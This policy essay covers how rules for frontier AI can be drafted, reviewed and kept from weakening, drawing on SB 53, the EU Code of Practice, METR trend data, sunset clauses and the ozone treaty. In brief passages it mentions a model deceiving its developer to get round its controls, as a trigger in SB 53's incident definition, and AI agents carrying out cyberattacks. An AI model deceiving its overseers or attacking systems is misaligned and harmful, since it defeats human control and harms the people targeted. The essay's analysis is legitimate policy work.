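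Before the drafters meet, Congress should write down the principles for both texts, the deadlines and the voting rule. It should also name two members of the committee that will receive the bill, one from each party, to sponsor it. The sponsors would attend the drafters' meetings without a vote, so that someone in Congress can warn the drafters about a clause that has no chance of passing and will understand the text when it arrives.

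The timetable below is invented, but the intervals are realistic for a bill of a few pages.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The drafters deliver and publish both texts, with reasons |
| 30 | A panel finishes checking them against the principles |
| 60 | The drafters return a corrected version, if the panel found faults |
| 75 | The panel finishes its second check |
| 120 | Deadline for Congress to vote on the bill |
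| 150 | The body closes if Congress has rejected the bill or failed to vote |
| 300 | Deadline for the agency to adopt the protocol or return it with reasons |
| 330 | The body closes in any case |

After day 0 the drafters may change only what the panel or the agency sends back, which keeps them from reopening old arguments. Ten of the 15 drafters could leave on day 75. The other five and three or four technical staff would answer legislators' questions, but the five would have no power to start new work.

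Congress would vote yes or no on the whole bill. Members who wanted a change would have to openly reject the bill and start an ordinary one. The bill could include the override of state AI laws that many developers want, so a company that lobbied against the audits would risk losing the override too. State legislators would dislike this bargain, and it is fair only if the federal rule is at least as strong as the state laws it replaces.

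Between days 120 and 300, the agency would take public comments on the protocol, as American law normally requires. If it returned the protocol on the last day, the drafters would have 30 days to answer. After that, the agency would have to finish the work with its own staff, including those who had moved from the drafting body.

On day 330 the remaining members would hand over their records and lose their budget, but the ban on taking the new posts would stay in force. Anyone who wanted a different passing score would then have to ask the agency.

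## Revising the rules after the drafters have gone

Models will keep improving after a drafting body closes, and a test that detected dangerous capabilities when the drafters wrote it may soon miss them. How soon depends on how fast AI improves. The evaluator METR tracks this by measuring the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this length had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic later put the doubling time at about four months, although the Institute used an 80% success rate.

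| If task length doubles every | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 1 year | Growth in 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 2 times | 17 times | 295 times |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 8 times | 64 times |
| 196 days | 1.4 times | 3.6 times | 13 times |

If the length of task the best model can handle doubles every four months, it will double three times before a yearly review and six times before a review held every two years. Suppose the best model could handle 16-hour tasks when the drafters finished. A year later, the best model would handle 128-hour tasks, or about three weeks' work, and after two years it would handle 1,024-hour tasks, or about half a year's work.

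These numbers are rough. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached that limit by spring 2026. In March a correction cut METR's values for recent models by up to 20%. The tasks are mostly software work, and a model that can do tasks eight times as long isn't necessarily eight times as dangerous. Extrapolation also gives absurd results fairly quickly, since nine years of four-month doublings would take a model from 16-hour tasks to tasks that take a million working years.

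But the drafters still have to pick a review date without knowing which row of the table will turn out to be right. After two years, the fastest and slowest rows differ by a factor of more than 20. This is a good reason to let someone bring the review forward, whatever date the drafters choose.

Reviewing too early also has drawbacks. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and her co-authors describes an "evidence dilemma", in which a hasty rule may entrench a policy that doesn't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. They see SB 53 partly as a way to collect evidence for better rules later, but that evidence only helps if someone has the power to use it.

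### Who may change the text

| Mechanism | Who changes the text | When | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing agency | The agency | Whenever it can finish a new rule | Public comments and the courts |
| Yearly advice on SB 53 | California's legislature | Advice every year, with no duty to act on it | A vote in both chambers and the governor's signature |
| Review of the EU Code | The AI Office, with whomever it invites | At least every two years | Presumably a new assessment by the Commission and the AI Board |
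| Sunset clause in ARI's blueprint | Congress | Within nine years | The whole scheme ends if Congress doesn't renew it |
| New temporary body | Its members | On a set date or after a trigger | Whoever adopts the text |
| Law that adopts a standard's latest version | The standard's authors | Whenever they publish a new edition | Sometimes an agency that can object |

American agencies often put off revising their rules, even though a standing agency keeps its staff and can start work on any day. Dickinson calls this "ossification". He argues that Congress, presidents and courts have added so many procedures to rulemaking over the years that agencies avoid it and instead issue informal guidance, which is harder for the public to challenge. He sees this as another reason to rely on general law, along with the risk that early rules lock in early designs.

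California may soon test that approach. In November the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters. A judgment could show how far courts can go without new legislation, but may take years. Ossification is a better reason to simplify an agency's procedure than to have no agency.

ARI would have its regulator revise standards on a fixed cycle, but doesn't say how long the cycle would be. ARI is particularly worried that developers will automate their own research and make progress faster than the reviews can follow. Each developer would therefore have to file a confidential report every quarter, including the share of its computing power used for autonomous research and the share of the resulting work that a human checks. If the level of automation changed materially between reports, the developer would have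 four business days to tell the government. The regulator could use these filings to see when the next review might come too late, though a filing wouldn't change a standard by itself.

### Advice that nobody has to follow

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires the state's Department of Technology to make yearly recommendations on three definitions: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The first report is due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider, among other things, federal and international thresholds and whether someone outside the company could verify that a model is covered. Its yearly task doesn't include the definition of a catastrophic risk, the deadline for reporting incidents or what a safety framework must contain.

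An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators replaced this stronger power with the yearly report, according to the California State Assembly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* confirms that only the legislature can now change the definition. The vetoed 2024 bill, the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, would also have allowed faster changes by having a state agency update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year, subject to approval by a new board.

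The difference could easily be a year. If the department recommends a change on 1 January 2027 and legislators pass it that autumn, it will normally take effect on 1 January 2028. If the four-month trend held, METR's measure would have grown eightfold in that year, and the evidence behind the recommendation would be more than a year old. But the definitions determine which companies the law covers, which is one argument for leaving them to elected legislators.

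The legislature will at least have more information. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the critical incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. One of Ziosi's co-authors has since joined that office, bringing some of the expertise behind the Carnegie report, but one of the report's advisers has gone to OpenAI.

SB 53 also contains a small example of a mandatory revision. If the Office of Emergency Services has accepted a federal incident-reporting rule as equivalent to California's, and the federal government later weakens that rule so that it no longer qualifies, the office must withdraw its acceptance. Officials still have to notice the change and decide whether the rule remains equivalent.

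Article 56 of the EU AI Act requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate reviews of the Code of Practice "as appropriate". The European Commission has promised a review at least every two years, which would put the first one no later than the summer of 2027. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* lists technological developments, new risks and experience with enforcement as reasons for an update, but none of these obliges the AI Office to act by a certain date.

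The Commission adds that the AI Office may propose a "streamlined process" for updates. This makes sense, because repeating the original ten months of drafting would use up much of the time between reviews. But with the chairs and the plenary gone, the easiest shortcut would be to ask the taskforce of signatories. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* argues that future revisions should be drafted openly, with fair access for all sides.

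Reviewers will also find it hard to tell whether the Code has worked, because it contains no key performance indicators (agreed measures of success). The Commission accepted this in 2025 because companies had only just begun to apply the Code, but encouraged them to develop indicators. If nobody has done so by 2027, the discussion will depend heavily on what the companies choose to report.

### Rules that expire

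A sunset clause forces legislators to reconsider a rule because the rule will otherwise expire. ARI's whole scheme would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Its parts would undergo staggered reviews in the later years, and the Government Accountability Office would examine each part before the end date.

Thomas Jefferson made the classic argument for expiry dates in a letter to James Madison in 1789. He thought that every constitution and every law should lapse after 19 years, about the length of a generation by his calculation. He did not think the power to repeal a bad law was enough, because factions and corruption could prevent a repeal that most people wanted. Madison replied that there would be uncertainty and violent struggles each time the laws expired.

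Factions can prevent a renewal too. After the September 2001 attacks, the United States set security standards for plants that hold dangerous chemicals, and Congress had to keep extending them. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 for another extension. One senator, Rand Paul, objected to passing it quickly, and the programme expired a few days later. The government lost its power to inspect more than 3,000 sites, and two years later Congress had not restored the programme.

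An AI rule would be at least as exposed, since a developer that dislikes it would only have to delay the renewal. ARI's reviews would help Congress decide but couldn't force a vote. A safer clause would end the regulator's power to write new standards on the expiry date but keep the existing ones in force until Congress replaced them. Legislators who supported the scheme would still have a reason to act, and its opponents would gain much less from delay. However, the existing standards would become outdated, possibly within months.

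The nine-year interval is better understood as a check on the regulator's existence, since it is far too long to be the normal gap between revisions.

### Calling another body

A law can also require a new drafting body on a fixed schedule, as Florida's constitution does every 20 years. Its Constitution Revision Commission has 37 members: the state's attorney general, 15 people chosen by the governor, nine by each of the two legislative leaders, and three by the chief justice. The commission sends its proposals straight to the voters, so legislators can't block them.

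Florida voters rejected all eight of the commission's proposals in 1978 and approved eight of nine in 1998. In 2018 they approved all seven on the ballot, after a court had removed an eighth. The 2018 commission had combined unrelated subjects in single proposals, including a ban on offshore drilling and a ban on vaping in indoor workplaces, so nobody could vote for one without the other. In 2022 almost 54% of voters voted to abolish the commission, short of the 60% needed to amend the state constitution.

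Florida's reviews start automatically, whether or not anyone in power wants one, and the proposals go directly to the people who decide. Both features would be useful for AI, but the 20-year interval is no guide to how often AI rules should be reviewed. A law on frontier AI could convene a small body every 18 months and guarantee its proposals a vote in the legislature. Each proposal should deal with one subject, to avoid bundling them as Florida did.

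A trigger can start a review sooner. In an informal example, Newsom called his panel of September 2026 after attacks by AI agents, and it reported within two months. But he didn't have to call it. A trigger written into law could be a type of incident, a test result or a sudden change in the quarterly filings that ARI proposes.

The wording of the trigger would matter a great deal. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident would be a poor trigger for a review, since it mostly requires that harm has already happened. The one exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls, but only outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, and only if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The developer would usually be the first to judge whether these conditions were met. A trigger that outsiders can observe, such as a confirmed break-in by an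 AI agent, would be harder to dispute. It would sometimes start an unnecessary review, but that does far less harm than missing a necessary one.

### Adopting the latest version of a standard

A legislature can avoid repeated votes by requiring companies to follow a technical standard "as amended". Each new edition of the standard then changes the companies' legal duties.

When an American federal agency adopts a private standard, it normally has to adopt one particular edition, and later editions have no legal effect until the agency adopts them too. This can leave very old standards in force. The federal safety rule on aerial lifts, the trucks with a raised platform for workers, still cites a standard from 1969. A test for AI models would be useless if it were even three years old.

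Adopting the latest version solves this but gives the committee that writes the standard a lot of control. Suppose the committee reduces the number of attempts a model gets at each dangerous task from ten to three. If the model succeeds in 5% of attempts, its chance of at least one success falls from about 40% to about 14%. If the law set the limit at 20%, the same model would fail the old test but pass the new one. No legislator would have voted on the change, and few people outside the committee would understand it. Even reading it could be difficult, because standards bodies often charge for their documents.

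The limits on private lawmaking also apply, so a federal statute of this kind would need to give an agency real power over each edition. The EU has a workable compromise, in which a new edition of a European standard gives companies the presumption of conformity only after the Commission has published a reference to it. An American agency could have 60 days to reject a new edition of an AI test, and the old edition would stay in force during that time. This review would be a formality unless the agency had staff who could run both tests.

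California may face this choice soon. According to CalMatters, the November report recommends state standards that refer to national and international ones. Whoever drafts the bill will have to decide whether those references cover only the current editions or all future ones as well.

### Two speeds in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, has a faster procedure for tightening controls on chemicals it already covers than for adding new ones. Member governments can tighten controls by agreeing on an "adjustment" at a meeting. If they can't reach consensus, two-thirds of those voting can adopt it, provided they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The adjustment binds every member about six months after formal notice, including those that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it. Expert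 panels support these decisions with an assessment at least every four years.

Governments used the fast procedure almost at once. The original treaty required richer countries to halve their use of CFCs, the main ozone-destroying chemicals, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the members agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996.

Adding new chemicals to the treaty requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In October 2016 governments agreed on an amendment to cut hydrofluorocarbons, greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs. It took effect in January 2019, and the United States ratified it only in 2022.

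The division is based on consent. A government that joins the treaty has already accepted that certain chemicals are harmful and that the limits on them may become stricter, but it hasn't agreed to limits on everything its industry might produce. A statute on AI could work the same way, with Congress listing the dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and an agency able to lower the permitted test score without another Act.

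However, AI may produce new kinds of danger faster than the chemical industry produced new gases, and a slow procedure for adding them to the rules would then fail when it was most needed. ARI addresses this by letting the regulator add risk areas to those in the statute. A compromise would be to let the regulator add a danger for 12 months, after which the addition would lapse unless Congress confirmed it.

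The treaty's success also owed much to chemical companies finding substitutes for CFCs and to governments, rather than companies, voting on the adjustments. If the members of an industry standards body voted on their own limits, a two-thirds rule would probably produce much slower progress.

### What makes constitutions last

In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied the national constitutions written since 1789. They estimated a constitution's life expectancy at only about 19 years, which happens to be the period Jefferson proposed. Wars, coups and economic crises explain some of the failures, but design also mattered. Constitutions tended to last longer if many groups helped make them, and if they were detailed and reasonably easy to amend.

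Being able to amend a text helps it last, because people who can repair it have less reason to replace it. Detail also helps, which is more surprising, since a short, general text might be expected to age better. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton suggest that drafters who settle the details have to bargain harder, and that groups who gain something specific have a reason to defend the result. A detailed text also needs more amendments, so the two features work best together.

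This complicates the advice to keep rules on AI abstract while the science is young. Detailed rules may do less harm than that advice implies if they can be amended quickly, but more if every correction needs a new statute. However, these correlations among constitutions may not be causal, and the US Constitution has survived for over two centuries despite being short and very hard to amend. Longevity also isn't the aim of a test protocol, since replacing a bad one after six months is better than keeping it for ten years.

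### How revisions weaken a rule

An open repeal attracts attention, so people who want a weaker rule may prefer to change a definition, an exemption or a test procedure. Under the ozone treaty, for example, richer countries were supposed to stop most uses of the pesticide methyl bromide in 2005, but the treaty allowed exemptions for critical uses. That year the United States received exemptions for more than a third of the amount it had used in 1991. Farmers had real difficulty replacing the chemical, but a reader of the treaty's main text, which still contained the ban, would have been misled about what was allowed.

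A rule can also weaken when nobody changes it. The political scientist Jacob Hacker calls this "drift". For instance, Congress left the federal minimum wage at $7.25 an hour from 2009 to 2025, and inflation cut its value by about a third. A threshold based on computing power also drifts when developers learn to build capable models with less of it.

Anthropic openly loosened its own rules. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised to pause the development of more powerful models if it didn't have adequate safeguards for them. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety goals and regular risk reports.

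Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone for the company to stop while its competitors carried on. Anthropic also argued that it couldn't be sure, with the existing science of testing, whether some models had crossed its thresholds, and that one company couldn't provide the strongest safeguards alone. Chris Painter of METR welcomed the emphasis on public reporting. But he worried that without firm thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

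Both sides have a point. A pledge that binds only the most careful company may move the work to a less careful one. But a promise to pause is most valuable when competition makes it hard to keep, and that is when Anthropic withdrew its promise. Competitors' behaviour is a weaker reason to loosen a binding rule, because the rule restricts every developer in the jurisdiction, though companies could still point to rivals abroad.

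The scaling policy was voluntary, and Anthropic had published a separate framework to comply with SB 53, but the law would allow a similar change to that framework. A large developer must review its framework every year and, within 30 days of a material change, publish the new version with a justification. The law does not prevent the new version from being weaker, and the public may learn of the change only after the company has made it.

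### Making it harder to loosen than to tighten

Published reasons work best if someone can reject them. In 1981 the Reagan administration's highway safety agency cancelled a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Insurers sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court held that the agency hadn't properly explained its decision, partly because it had never considered requiring airbags alone. The agency had to reconsider, and in 1984 it issued a new requirement. California could give its rule on frameworks some of the same force by requiring developers to justify a change 30 days before they make it and letting an official object.

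A law can also forbid any loosening of the rules. American law bars the Energy Department from weakening an efficiency standard for household appliances after issuing it. In 2004, a federal appeals court stopped the Bush administration from replacing a new standard for air conditioners with a less demanding one.

Such a rule also protects mistakes. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose. Chemists later learned to detect far smaller traces, and in 1992 a federal appeals court held that the Environmental Protection Agency couldn't make an exception for pesticide residues in processed food, even if the risk was trivial. Congress removed pesticides from the ban four years later. An early test for AI models might likewise turn out to block harmless models or delay an update that fixes a dangerous fault.

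ARI's ban on reducing the public's safety margin is more flexible. The regulator could drop a test that better safeguards had made unnecessary, provided the public was no less safe. This is sensible, but nobody has agreed on a unit for measuring safety margins, so the regulator could defend almost any change as neutral.

Outside reviewers could give a partial answer by running the old and new versions of a test on the same models. If more models pass the new version, the regulator should have to treat the change as a loosening and explain it. The comparison would catch the reduction from ten attempts to three, for example. It would be less reliable for capabilities that no existing model has, and it would require developers to keep older models available.

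Different voting thresholds are a milder protection than a ban. Suppose a board of 15 can tighten a standard with eight votes but needs ten to loosen it. If the board tightens a standard by eight votes to seven and the change proves to be a mistake, the seven opponents have to win over three of its eight supporters to reverse it. Members rarely like to admit a mistake, so companies might have to follow the flawed standard for years.

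The board could limit that damage by making narrowly passed decisions temporary. A stricter standard that passed with eight or nine votes would take effect at once but expire after 12 months unless ten members confirmed it. By then the members would have a year of test results from real models. A developer that opposed the standard would have an incentive to make those results look bad, so the reviewers who assess the results shouldn't depend on developers for money or access.
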